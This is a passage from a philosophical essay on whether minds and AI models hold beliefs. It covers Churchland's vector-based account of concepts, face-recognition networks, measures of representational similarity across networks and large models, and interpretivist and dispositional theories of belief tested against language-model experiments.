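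A pattern of activity is a vector (a list of numbers). A set of weights is a matrix, which turns one list into another. In the stool and table network, the weights turned two numbers into one. For Churchland, thinking consists of transforming vectors in this way, from one population of neurons to the next and eventually to the muscles.

Churchland extends the idea to explanation. A Japanese study of his philosophy of science, *チャーチランドの神経計算論的理論観*, takes two examples from the 1989 book. In one, someone sees what looks like a piece of string sticking out of a bush and recognizes it as a tail when the "mouse" prototype becomes active. In the other, someone looks at the stripes on Jupiter and understands them when the prototype of a spinning, deformable body becomes active. Churchland thinks that reaching the right region of the map is all there is to understanding, whereas a philosopher who favors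 sentences would look for premises, perhaps "mice have thin tails". He also thinks that a scientific theory is itself an activation space shaped by training.

The mouse example depends on a process he calls vector completion, in which a network fills in the missing part of a pattern. A network of four units is enough to show it. Suppose the network has to remember the pattern (1, 1, −1, −1). Join every two units with a weight equal to the product of their values, so that units with the same sign have a weight of 1 between them and units with opposite signs have a weight of −1. Now present the pattern with the second unit blank: (1, 0, −1, −1). To fill the gap, multiply each of the other units by its weight to the second unit, and add:

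(1 × 1) + (−1 × −1) + (−1 × −1) = 3

The sum is positive, so the second unit switches to 1, which restores the full pattern. Like the conclusion of an inductive inference, the result goes beyond the input, but no step used a general statement as a premise.

### A network that recognizes faces

Churchland's favorite illustration, detailed in *The Engine of Reason*, is a network that the computer scientist Garrison Cottrell and his colleagues built around 1990. Its input layer has 4,096 units, one for each point in a 64-by-64-point photograph, and each unit's activity matches the brightness at its point. These units connect to 80 units in the middle, which connect to 8 output units. The outputs signal whether the picture shows a face, whether the face is male or female, and whose it is. The network has about 328,000 weights in total.

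The training set had 64 photographs of 11 people and 13 pictures without a face. The weights began at random values, so the first answers were worthless. After each picture, the training procedure compared the outputs with the correct answer and changed every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It went through the set repeatedly until the errors were very small.

The trained network made no mistakes on the pictures it had learned from, but it could have memorized them. It also identified the right person in 98% of new photographs of the same people. With people it had never seen, it still distinguished faces from other things without error, and it got the sex right about 81% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. So it had learned something general about male and female faces, though from a very small sample of 11 people.

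Each middle unit responded to a pattern spread over the whole picture, something like a blurred face, rather than to a single feature such as a nose or a chin. The code is therefore distributed, with all 80 units active to some degree for every face.

Churchland describes an experiment in which researchers covered a fifth of a photograph of a woman called Mary with a gray bar across her eyes. The network still identified her. When the researchers converted the activity of the middle layer back into a picture, it showed eyes roughly like Mary's. The weights had encoded both the fact that faces have eyes and the particular look of Mary's.

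The map also holds relations between categories. The points for Mary, Janet and Liz all lie in the region for female faces, which doesn't overlap with the region for male ones. Churchland counts this as information that all three are female and that no females are males. A sentence can state that information accurately, which fits the description claim fairly well. But the network has no separate item for each of these facts, and that counts strongly against the storage claim. It is less clear that the network knows these facts, because it can sort a photograph but cannot use "no females are males" as a premise for anything else. By Cummins's standard, the proposition therefore has the same status as the chess program's advice about queens.

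### Face cells and cells for a single person

*The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain* (2017) provides more direct evidence about brains than a model of 80 units does. For the paper, Le Chang and Doris Tsao recorded about 200 cells in areas of the macaque brain that respond to faces. They generated artificial faces from 50 numbers, 25 for shape and 25 for appearance, such as skin tone, so each face was a point in a space with 50 axes.

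Each cell's firing rate turned out to depend on where a face fell along one direction in that space. Suppose the space had only two axes, and a cell fired at a rate of three times the first number plus the second. The faces (1, 3) and (2, 0) would look different, but both would make the cell fire at a rate of 6. Chang and Tsao found real cells that responded the same way to quite dissimilar faces, as this sort of code predicts. One cell therefore can't identify a person, but from all the cells together the researchers could reconstruct the face the monkey was looking at, and the reconstructions were very close to the originals.

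This is a very good example of a map in activation space. It supports Churchland's axes better than his prototypes, though, because the cells' responses kept rising or falling along their preferred direction instead of peaking at a typical face. It also concerns what an animal is seeing at the moment, so it doesn't show how the animal stores the fact that one individual outranks another.

It doesn't show that experience builds the map, either. Churchland argues that concepts must be learned because the genome has far too few letters to set the strength of every connection. But no nativist claims that genes set each connection, just as they don't fix the position of each hair. In 2008 Yoichi Sugita reported that monkeys he had raised without seeing any faces for their first months could still tell faces apart almost as well as normal monkeys. This counts against Churchland's account of where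 maps come from, but not his account of their format, since a map can be partly innate.

Some human cells behave differently. In *Invariant Visual Representation by Single Neurons in the Human Brain* (2005), Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded from epilepsy patients with electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. One cell fired when the patient saw various pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston, but hardly at all for those of other people, animals or buildings. Another fired for photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her in a mask, and her written name.

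A cell that responds to both a person's face and her name looks more like a word than like a point on a map of faces. But there must be many Aniston cells, because an electrode is very unlikely to have landed next to the only one in the brain before her picture happened to be shown. Each presumably also responds to things that nobody tested. The recorded cell later responded to Lisa Kudrow, who appeared with Aniston in *Friends*. So the code is probably sparse, meaning that each item activates few cells and each cell responds to few items. Such cells would help link a face quickly to a house or an event, which slowly learned maps could not do alone. They give Fodor's side something like a vocabulary, but not the rules of combination that a language also needs.

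### Whether two networks can share a concept

If a concept is a region in a particular activation space, it is hard to see how two people could have the same one, because no two brains have the same neurons or connections. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore raised this objection against Churchland through the 1990s.

In the simple diagrams in Churchland's books, the axes of face space stand for features such as the width of the nose, and we can tell a face's content from its position only if the axes already mean something. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, first ask where that meaning comes from. They argue that if the axis for redness gets its meaning from its causal connection with red things, the concept of a dog could just as well get its meaning from its connection with dogs, and the map is unnecessary.

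People also have different axes. Suppose one person thinks Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and another has never heard of Guadalajara. Distance from Guadalajara is then an axis in the first person's space and missing from the second's. How similar are their concepts of Nebraska? Fodor and Lepore say that talk of vectors brings us no closer to an answer than we were when philosophers asked how many beliefs two people must share to share a concept.

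Churchland's eventual answer was to ignore the axes and look only at where a point lies in relation to the other points, which can be compared between networks of any size. He imagines two networks that have each learned to sort photographs into four families, so that four prototypes form the corners of an irregular solid in each activation space. To translate between the networks, one removes all the labels, lays the longest edge of one solid along the longest edge of the other, and turns one solid until the corners meet, trying its mirror image as well. Corners that coincide have the same meaning. If the fit is imperfect, their meanings are only similar, and if nothing fits even roughly, the networks have incommensurable concepts.

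### Comparing the distances

Cottrell and Aarre Laakso had meanwhile tested the idea on real networks, first in a conference paper, *How Can I Know What You Think?*, and then in a longer article in 2000. Shea (2003) describes the method in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*. They trained networks to sort 627 color samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The networks received the samples in four encodings, with 96, 12, 5 or 1 input units, and had between 1 and 10 units in the middle layer. After training, Laakso and Cottrell presented every sample again, recorded the middle layer's activity, and calculated the distance between each pair of patterns. They then ranked the pairs by distance and scored how closely the rankings of different networks matched. A score of 1 means that two rankings are identical, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other.

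Networks with three or more middle units all received high similarity scores when compared with one another, whatever their size and encoding. The input patterns matched much less well across encodings, so the networks must have become alike by learning the task.

Three samples are enough to see how this works. Suppose that one network has two middle units and another has three, and that they respond to a red, an orange and a blue sample like this (in arbitrary units of activity):

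| Sample | Two-unit network | Three-unit network |
|---|---|---|
| Red | (0, 0) | (1, 4, 1) |
| Orange | (3, 0) | (3, 6, 2) |
| Blue | (0, 4) | (3.83, 1.17, 1) |

To find a distance, take the difference on each axis, square it, add the squares, and take the square root. In the two-unit network:

red to orange: √(3² + 0²) = 3

red to blue: √(0² + 4²) = 4

orange to blue: √(3² + 4²) = 5

In the three-unit network:

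red to orange: √(2² + 2² + 1²) = 3

red to blue: √(2.83² + 2.83² + 0²) = 4

orange to blue: √(0.83² + 4.83² + 1²) = 5

The networks have different numbers of units and respond to each color with different levels of activity, yet the three colors form the same triangle in both. Laakso and Cottrell's measure gives a perfect 1 because the order of the distances is the same. Churchland's measure divides the difference between the lengths of each pair of corresponding sides by the sum of their lengths, averages the results, and subtracts the average from 1. Every difference here is zero, so it also gives 1.

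Now add a third network, in which red is 5 from orange and 4 from blue, and orange is 3 from blue. The order of the distances is reversed, so Laakso and Cottrell's measure gives −1. Churchland's gives

1 − (2/8 + 0/8 + 2/8)/3 = 0.83

which sounds high for a network that has its colors back to front. A score like this means little until one knows what unrelated networks would get.

That calculation used the labels. Without them, Churchland's procedure of turning one shape until it covers the other finds a perfect fit, because the third network's triangle also has sides of 3, 4 and 5. The fit pairs orange with orange, but it pairs red in the first network with blue in the third, because the sides of length 3 and 4 meet at red in the first triangle and at blue in the third. If shape alone determines meaning, the pattern that red things cause in the first network means the same as the pattern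 that blue things cause in the third.

### What the distances leave open

Fodor and Lepore would regard that result as a refutation, since for them a concept's content is whatever in the world it is connected to. Churchland would accept the result. In 1998 he said that a point gets its content partly from its position among other points and partly from its causal relations to the environment. He now holds that sameness of meaning doesn't depend on those causal relations, and that a concept portrays the world without automatically referring to anything in it. He can add that a perfect fit between the wrong corners is easy with three points and very unlikely with hundreds. Having hundreds of points makes the translation unique, but it doesn't attach either map to colors. If sounds or smells had the same pattern of similarities, a map of them would fit just as well.

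This problem never arose in Laakso and Cottrell's experiment, because they knew which sample had caused each pattern and compared only networks trained on the same samples. Shea concludes that under those conditions a high score is good evidence of shared content, but a low score is weak evidence of different content. If two networks grouped the same things together but arranged the groups differently, he would still say the groups had the same content. He thinks the content comes from the features of the samples that explain how the network succeeds at its task, and the distances only show which patterns belong to the same group.

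Fodor and Lepore also accuse Churchland of confusing neural similarity with similarity of content. Suppose two people place rocks identically on scales of hardness, color and weight, but one of them also has a scale for how alive things are and puts rocks above turtles on it. Matching the three shared scales doesn't make their concepts of a rock alike. Shea replies that this argument assumes each added unit adds a scale of meaning, and Laakso and Cottrell's networks are counterexamples, because they had different numbers of units but grouped colors in the same way. I think he is right about the units, but the person who considers rocks more alive than turtles would surely also put rocks closer to animals, so a measure of all the distances would show a difference. It wouldn't establish how large a difference is compatible with sharing the concept.

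Their remaining argument is that similarity is the wrong relation. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is in a coma. A landscape with a tiger in it may look very much like one without, and an animal that treats them alike is likely to be killed. A network theorist can reply that two nearby points can lie on opposite sides of a border and so produce quite different responses. Shea suggests measuring distances by the difference they make to the next layer, which would put the two landscapes far apart. But the measure then depends on what the system does with its map, not just on the map's shape.

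### Do large models arrive at the same map?

Neuroscientists now routinely compare distances. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, proposed the method for testing computer models against recordings of brain activity when nobody knows which unit in the model corresponds to which measurement. According to the survey *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023), researchers have since compared people with monkeys, brains with networks, and the meanings of words in different languages.

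In 2024 Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that large AI models are converging on one way of representing the world, even when some learn from pictures and others from text. They measured how similar two models were by counting how many of an item's nearest neighbors in one model's activation space were also its nearest neighbors in the other's. Among 78 vision models, the more capable ones were more similar to each other. When language models were given captions and vision models were given the matching pictures, the language models that predicted text better were also more similar to the vision models. Huh and colleagues suggest that pictures and captions both reflect the same world, so any system that learns enough from either will recover the same structure.

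If Huh and colleagues are right, Churchland's optimism about translation was justified on a scale he had no reason to expect. But the best agreement between language and vision was about 0.16 out of a possible 1, which means fewer than two shared neighbors when ten are counted for each item. They do not settle whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Rishi Jha and colleagues came closer to Churchland's procedure with the labels removed. They trained a system to translate between the activation spaces of different text models without telling it which points came from the same text. Its translations often landed very near the correct point. But all of these models had learned from text, probably much of it of the same kind, so this is weaker evidence that a common world explains the similarity between their spaces.

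Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić question the measurements. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), they argue that wider and deeper networks get higher similarity scores simply because of their size. They shuffled the items to see what score the same networks would get by chance, and when they corrected for it, most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared. Models that learned from pictures and from text still tended to agree about which items were neighbors, but not about how far apart the neighbors were. Agreement about neighbors would be enough to support shared categories, but not the matching of distances that Churchland's translation relies on.

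A high score may also come from the choice of items. If every animal in a test set is furry and nothing else is, a network that sorts by texture will produce much the same distances as one that sorts by kind. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues attribute contradictory findings about brains and vision networks to researchers mistakenly inferring similar mechanisms from similar distances. Brown and Farivar, in *The topology of representational geometry* (2025), add that comparing distances pair by pair can miss the overall shape, such as whether the points form a ring. Researchers have not agreed on which measure to use, and The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* calls the literature "hopelessly replete with competing methods".

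Matthew Brown, a former student of Churchland's, argues in *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now* (Blog of the APA, 2026) that Churchland's theory applies to language models with only minor changes. If Churchland is right, a language model's activation space is its representation of the world, and its transformations of vectors are its reasoning. Brown admits that the model's knowledge would be secondhand, because it comes through language, which Churchland considered a poor medium for representing things. His argument also faces a difficulty from the debate about symbols. Tensor products are vectors too, and a network that used them would transform vectors and handle the structure of sentences at the same time. Showing that a language model works with vectors is therefore not enough to show that it works in Churchland's way rather than Fodor's.

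Networks that produce the same output can differ in how orderly their maps are. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), by Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, compares small networks that draw the same picture, such as a skull. Each network takes the position of a point and returns its color. One version came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors repeatedly chose the images they liked best from sets of random variations. The researchers trained the other in the ordinary way to reproduce the finished image. In the Picbreeder network, changing a single weight could open and close the skull's mouth and leave the rest intact. In the trained network, changing a weight usually distorted the picture in ways that made no sense.

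Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models have the same hidden disorder, with one regularity stored in several unconnected pieces and unrelated regularities mixed together. They tested only tiny networks that each draw one picture, so this remains a conjecture for large models. But the example shows that two networks can produce identical outputs and still differ in what they have learned about the picture's structure. Churchland would have wanted to know about this difference, since he argues in an essay on Alan Turing that we should judge a candidate for intelligence by the procedure it uses rather than the function it computes.

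## Belief without inner sentences

Fodor and Churchland both assume that beliefs, if there are any, are sentence-like items inside the head. Fodor expects science to find them, and Churchland doesn't. Defenders of the third position reject the assumption. They take "Sydney thinks there is beer in the fridge" to describe how Sydney acts and would act, and perhaps how she thinks and feels. The description can be true whatever her brain stores, even if it stores no sentences. They therefore use propositions to describe beliefs without assuming that the brain stores them.

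### Patterns in behavior

Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who meets a speaker of a completely unknown language. The interpreter can't work out what the speaker's words mean without knowing what she believes, or what she believes without knowing what her words mean. So he assumes that she is mostly rational and mostly right about her surroundings, and looks for the combination of beliefs, desires and meanings that best fits her behavior. Davidson called this radical interpretation, and thought having beliefs is a matter of being interpretable in this way.

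Dennett's version drops the unknown language. We take what he calls the intentional stance when we predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He calls anything we can usefully predict this way an intentional system, and *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) notes that, for him, some computers clearly qualify.

This can make beliefs sound like useful fictions. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) replies by comparing them to centers of gravity. Nobody will find a center of gravity by taking a ship apart, but an engineer needs to know where it is to tell whether the ship will capsize. Dennett also defines his "lost sock center", the middle of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost, which is just as well defined but useless. He thinks we should take centers of gravity seriously because they help us describe real forces, and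 beliefs because they help us predict what people do.

Prediction works only if there is some order in the data, so Dennett needs a test for whether a pattern is real. He counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. His example is a picture made of 900 black or white dots, which takes 900 bits to list dot by dot. If the picture consists of evenly spaced black bars, it can be described by a short rule and a list of the dots that break it. Ten bits are enough to number any dot, so nine wrong dots add only about 90 bits. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, listing them one by one would take 2,250 bits, but the most efficient code would need only about 730. If half are wrong at random, no code is shorter than the full list, so the pattern is no longer there.

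A complete record of Sydney's movements would be very long. "She wants a beer and thinks there is one in the fridge" covers many of them, with some mistakes. Those mistakes don't make the belief unreal, just as a few wrong dots don't make the bars unreal. Dennett calls this view mild realism and places it between Fodor's "industrial-strength Realism" and the view of the philosopher Richard Rorty, for whom the pattern is only in the eye of the beholder.

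The test seems to count too many things as believers. We can predict what a thermostat will do by supposing that it wants the room at 20 degrees and thinks the room is colder. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, point out that an account as coarse as Dennett's might also count chess computers and simple chatbots as true believers. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests that talk of beliefs is legitimate only when it unifies episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. Sydney's belief about the fridge explains why she walks to the kitchen, why she tells a guest to help himself, and why she doesn't stop at the shop. These episodes share no physical description. But the same mechanical explanation applies each time the thermostat switches on, so attributing a belief to it adds nothing.

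The restriction also gives an interpreter a reason to agree with Cummins about the chess program. If the program believed that it should get its queen out early, we would expect it to clear a path for the queen and to reconsider after losing enough games. From the designer's remark, we can predict little beyond the program's habit of bringing its queen out early.

### A profile of dispositions

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel holds that believing plaid dungarees are hideous is having a certain profile of dispositions. The believer tends to say they are hideous when asked, refuses to wear them, feels revolted at the sight of them, and thinks less of the taste of a friend who wears them. Each of these holds only if nothing interferes, since a tactful person may keep quiet about a friend's new pair. No one can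 list all the dispositions. For example, someone who wants to put off a suitor might choose to wear plaid dungarees, and her readiness to do so is part of her belief that they are hideous.

Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert's brain makes her outgoing, but being an extravert consists in acting, thinking and feeling as extraverts do, so someone with a very different brain could be just as extraverted. He calls the corresponding view of belief superficialism because it makes belief depend entirely on surface facts. Davidson and Dennett are superficialists too, but Schwitzgebel counts conscious experience as part of the surface, along with behavior. He excludes neurons and the low-level organization of the mind.

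Schwitzgebel defends the view by asking why we care what people believe. Suppose your friend Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous. Your friend Jordan has all the same dispositions but a radically different inner architecture, so a stricter theorist says that Jordan merely "schmelieves" it. When you choose birthday presents, you will want a word that covers both of them, and you will use it for new acquaintances whose brains you know nothing about. Schwitzgebel thinks "believe" is already that word, or should have been. A follower of Fodor can answer that scientists have different purposes, and that they may be right to distinguish the two cases, just as geologists were right to separate the two minerals that jewelers call jade. Schwitzgebel doesn't object to such research, but he thinks it would produce a theory of how humans or mammals believe, which we couldn't use to decide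 whether an alien does.

The account easily explains the endless beliefs that come with knowing there are eight planets. A person who knows this is disposed to agree with each of them, and there is no further question of how many she has stored.

Schwitzgebel's account also allows for cases between believing and not believing. Imagine a man whose office has moved from the second floor to the third. He gives visitors the right directions, but most mornings he presses the button for the second floor and is surprised when the doors open. Does he believe that his office is on the third floor? If believing it means having a stored sentence, there should be a definite answer, perhaps that he has two conflicting sentences and uses them on different occasions. For Schwitzgebel, the man matches only part of the profile for that belief, and once we have said which part, there is no further fact about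 whether he believes it.

Because Schwitzgebel counts experience as part of the profile, a machine without consciousness could at best be an in-between case. For practical purposes, he defines belief*, which requires only the behavior and what we can define in terms of it. A language model believes* something if it consistently gives that answer when asked, relies on that answer when it is relevant to other questions, rarely contradicts it, and sticks to it unless it meets contrary evidence. In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then listed the elements in order and concluded that the answer was cobalt. He decided that the models of that time might have beliefs* about very common knowledge, such as the capital of France, but not about facts like this one. Models have become far more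 capable since then.

### One map instead of many beliefs

Schwitzgebel doesn't say what produces the dispositions, but a third version of the view attributes them to a map-like representation. In 1929, the philosopher Frank Ramsey described a belief of the most basic kind as a map of neighboring space by which we steer. David Lewis later took up the comparison, and in the 1990s David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson developed it into an explicit rival to the language of thought. On their theory, each person has one large representation of how things are, and we divide it into sentences only when we report it. Lewis suggested that "beliefs" might then be a bogus plural, like "the blues", because it wouldn't refer to several separate things.

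These maps differ from Churchland's, which place similar kinds of thing near one another. A map in Ramsey's sense shows how particular things are arranged, and it is wrong if they are arranged differently.

A map of a village with ten landmarks, all at different latitudes, shows which landmark in each pair is further north. Those facts could be written as 45 sentences, one for each pair. None of the sentences is more basic than the others, and none has its own part of the map. If the mapmaker corrects the pub's position, up to nine of the 45 change at once. Someone who stored the sentences separately would have to find and correct each affected sentence. A disadvantage of the map is that it can't show that the pub is north of the school without also showing how far north.

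Maps also weaken one of the main arguments for inner sentences. Camp (2018), in *Why Maps are Not Propositional*, points out that many maps are systematic and productive, because what a map represents depends by rule on its markers and their positions. Anyone who can draw the pub north of the church can draw the church north of the pub. So if thought is systematic, as Fodor and Pylyshyn argue, then thoughts have recombinable parts, but those parts need not combine as they do in a sentence.

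According to Camp, propositional structure has four features. It is digital, meaning that it is built from discrete elements. It is universal, because the same way of combining elements works for any subject matter. It is asymmetrical, because the parts play different roles, as when a name fills a gap in a predicate such as "is tall". And it is recursive, because the result of one combination can go into another, as in "Ann thinks that Bill is tall". Camp finds little evidence that maps have these features. Their markers are side by side in a single layout, with no hierarchy among them.

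Michael Rescorla, who also denies that maps contain predicates, points out that blank space on a map can represent absence. If a map marks churches, it represents a street with no church marker as having no church, whereas a guidebook that mentions no churches on that street doesn't thereby represent it as having none.

### Where maps run out

A map can show that something is absent by leaving a space blank or, more explicitly, by using a crossed-out symbol. These methods can represent "there is no well by the church", but not "it is not true both that the well is dry and that the pub is shut", which rules out the combination without specifying which half is false.

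Disjunction is harder. To show that the well is either by the church or by the school, the mapmaker can draw it faintly in both places. But to show that either the well is by the church or the pub is shut, he needs a new convention for linking two unrelated markers. Quantifiers cause similar trouble. A map can show that every house on a street is red by coloring them all, but it has no obvious way to show that there is a well somewhere in the village, because a marker has to go in a particular place. In an earlier article, *Thinking with Maps* (2007), Camp allowed that mapmakers can add conventions to cover some of this, though the more they add, the less the result works like a map.

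A map theorist can instead treat uncertainty as a set of maps. Someone who isn't sure where the well is has one map for each possibility, and she learns by discarding maps. A set of maps can represent any disjunction, but the number of maps grows quickly. Ten independent yes-or-no questions require 1,024 maps, and twenty require more than a million. A brain would need a compact way to represent the set, and a list of sentences is one.

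Maps seem a good model for knowing one's way around, but a poor one for the thought that if the trains are on strike, either Ann or Bill will be late. Piantadosi's experiments suggest that people use something like logical connectives when they learn what words like "wudsy" mean. Camp makes no claim about brains in her chapter, which is about maps on paper. She notes that an extremely long sentence could capture everything a map conveys. Even a mind that used only maps would therefore have true and false beliefs that we could report, which is all the description claim requires.

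### A table that answers every question

If beliefs depend on behavior alone, a machine could have them without doing anything that resembles thinking. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined programmers who write out every sensible typed conversation up to an hour long. Their machine finds one that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would pass any conversation test of up to an hour, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster.

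The table would be too large to exist. If a conversation has twenty remarks and each could take a thousand sensible forms, there are 10⁶⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of atoms in the Earth. Any real system that talks well must produce its answers from something much smaller, so talking well is good evidence of internal organization. But this reply treats behavior as evidence for belief, while interpretivists say that belief consists in behavior. Dennett's test doesn't exclude the table either, because a description in terms of beliefs would be much shorter than the table.

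Schwitzgebel accepts that superficialists like Davidson and Dennett are committed to something at least as strange. On their view, a block of solid balsa wood would find plaid dungarees hideous if it always acted and reacted exactly like someone who does. His own version avoids this as long as the wood feels nothing, but it then excludes the wood because it lacks consciousness, not because it lacks inner structure.

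### Rival interpretations

Two different sets of beliefs and desires may fit the same behavior. Suppose a woman will pay up to $10 for a ticket that wins her an umbrella if it rains tomorrow. She may think the chance of rain is one half and value the umbrella at $20, or think the chance is one quarter and value it at $40. To find out which, we offer her a ticket that wins the same umbrella if a fair coin lands heads, and again she will pay up to $10. So she seems to value the umbrella at $20 and think the chance of rain is one half.

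But it shows this only if the umbrella is worth the same to her in all weathers. Suppose that she gives rain a chance of one quarter and values the umbrella at $40 if it rains and $13.33 if it doesn't. The first ticket is then worth a quarter of $40, or $10. The second is worth

½ × (¼ × $40 + ¾ × $13.33) = $10

so this interpretation fits both choices as well. We could ask her how likely she thinks rain is, but her answer is one more piece of behavior to interpret.

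Davidson thought such differences were usually harmless, like the difference between Fahrenheit and Celsius. That comparison doesn't fit the umbrella case, because the two interpretations differ on whether she thinks it will probably stay dry. Dennett accepts that if two interpretations ever did equally well over a whole life, no deeper fact would decide between them, though he thinks such a tie is very unlikely.

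A 2026 conference abstract, *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, applies the problem to Chalmers's proposal for a running log of an AI system's attitudes. If incompatible sets of attitudes satisfy every constraint on interpretation equally well, there is no uniquely correct log, and what gets logged will depend partly on the interpreter's prior choices. The abstract concludes that we must either give up interpretivism or justify stricter constraints. Facts about the system's inner workings are an obvious source of such constraints, but using them to settle what the system believes means giving up the claim that inner workings don't matter.

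### Acting because of a belief

The machinery also seems to matter to why someone acted. Suppose a man believes that a café has the best coffee in town and that an old friend he would like to see goes there. Either belief would be enough to take him there, but one morning he goes just for the coffee. He has both beliefs and all the dispositions that come with them, so what makes it true that he acted on the first? Davidson himself argued in 1963 that the reason someone acts on is the one that causes the action. Fodor cared even more about mental causes. Grzankowski and colleagues quote his remark that "it's the end of the world" if his wanting something isn't literally responsible for his reaching for it.

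Schwitzgebel replies that "because" doesn't always introduce an inner cause. A glass can break because it was fragile, and fragility is a disposition. This shows that a disposition can explain an action, but it doesn't resolve the café case, where the man had two dispositions and only one led him to act. Schwitzgebel could look for differences at the surface. Perhaps the man would have turned back if the coffee machine had been broken, or perhaps he was thinking about coffee on the way. If there are no such differences, Schwitzgebel has to say either that there is no fact about which reason moved the man or that the fact lies deeper than the surface. Many people will find the first answer hard to accept. The second requires beliefs that can act separately as causes, which is part of what philosophers call propositional modularity.

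### Sixteen questions and one number

If believing something means behaving in a sufficiently unified way, researchers can test for belief without examining the system's internals. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) did this with nine language models. They tested whether a single number, which they treat as the model's degree of belief, predicted its answers to many different questions about the same case.

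They used three kinds of case. In the first, a model read a patient's profile and had to judge whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to discover who is secretly a werewolf, and had to judge whether a certain player was one. In the third, it read a description of a social science experiment and had to predict which of two conditions would produce the higher average result. There were 500 cases of each kind, and each model answered 16 prompts about every case. For the kidney patients, these were as follows:

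| Kind of prompt | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Report of likelihood | 3 | Give the probability as a number |
| Plain decision | 1 | Recommend screening or not |
| Decision with a stated threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability is at least 20% |
| Bet | 4 | Win 4 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not |
| Decision with stated costs | 4 | Missing a case is 4 times as bad as screening a healthy patient |

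The last three examples are versions of the same decision. If *p* is the probability of disease, the bet is worth taking when 4*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 20%. Smolin and Wilder included matching sets for 5%, 10%, 20% and 33.3% to see whether a model's choices changed with the wording.

They assumed that each case has a hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, and that the chance of a "yes" to a given prompt rises with *z*:

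logit(chance of yes) = α + β × logit(*z*)

Here logit(*x*) is the natural logarithm of *x*/(1 − *x*), and each prompt has its own α and β, with β above zero. If a prompt has α = 2.77 and β = 2, the model is equally likely to answer yes or no when *z* is 0.2. The chance of a yes is 94% when *z* is 0.5 and about 17% when *z* is 0.1. A larger β would make the switch from no to yes sharper.

Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β from one set of cases. For cases they had kept back, they then worked out *z* from the three reports of likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also worked out *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the reports. They scored the predictions by concordance, the proportion of pairs of cases put in the right order, where guessing would get 0.5. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variance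 in their answers. Less capable models scored much lower. Their answers also tended to rise with *z*, but weakly and noisily. Allowing two hidden numbers for each case instead of one hardly improved the predictions.

In a harder test, they estimated the relationship from two of the three types of decision (thresholds, bets and costs) and predicted the third. They also estimated it from two subjects, such as medicine and Werewolf, and predicted the remaining one, and then combined the two tests. For the best models, concordance stayed close to 1 and the predictions explained about 60% to 80% of the variance. The weaker models were noticeably harder to predict than in the easier test. Wording also affected the weaker models more. They often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently. This effect was largely absent in the strongest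 model.

By Dennett's standard this is a real pattern, because 500 numbers and a few settings for each prompt largely reproduce 8,000 answers in each subject. The bets and thresholds are worded differently enough to partly meet the requirement that a belief unify disparate episodes. For the best models, asking for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance that Smolin and Wilder got from all the other answers combined.

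The result is weaker evidence about belief in general. Every question concerned a single yes-or-no fact, and a device with one dial and 16 switches, each set to a different point on the dial, would do perfectly. The experiment doesn't show whether a model that thinks a patient has kidney disease also draws the conclusions a doctor would, such as that some drugs are now risky, or whether it can recombine the parts of that thought. Each prompt also told the model to write out its reasoning before answering, so a capable model may well have estimated a probability in its text each time and then applied the rule in the prompt. Its behavior would still be consistent, but the consistency might come from the written reasoning rather than from a belief the model already held.

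Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write several separate lines of reasoning about the same case and then give a probability several times after each. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which line of reasoning preceded them. This is some evidence that a model's opinion about a case depends partly on its weights and partly on the conversation it is in.

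### Whether language models have goals

Interpretivists attribute beliefs and desires together. A system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for those actions to promote them. Smolin and Wilder supplied the goals in most of their prompts by stating a threshold, a payoff or a cost. The experiment therefore avoids the umbrella problem, at least if the models accept the stated payoffs, but it doesn't show whether the models want anything.

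Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, think there is strong evidence that language models represent the world, but they call it an open question whether the models have stable dispositions to act. Most models only produce text, which Goldstein and Levinstein don't see as an obstacle, since a person who could act only by typing would still have beliefs and desires. They are impressed by coding agents, which break a job into steps, run tests, and change their plans when something fails. But the user sets an agent's goal, the agent typically starts each session with no memory of the last, and its behavior may reflect a patchwork of influences from training and instructions.

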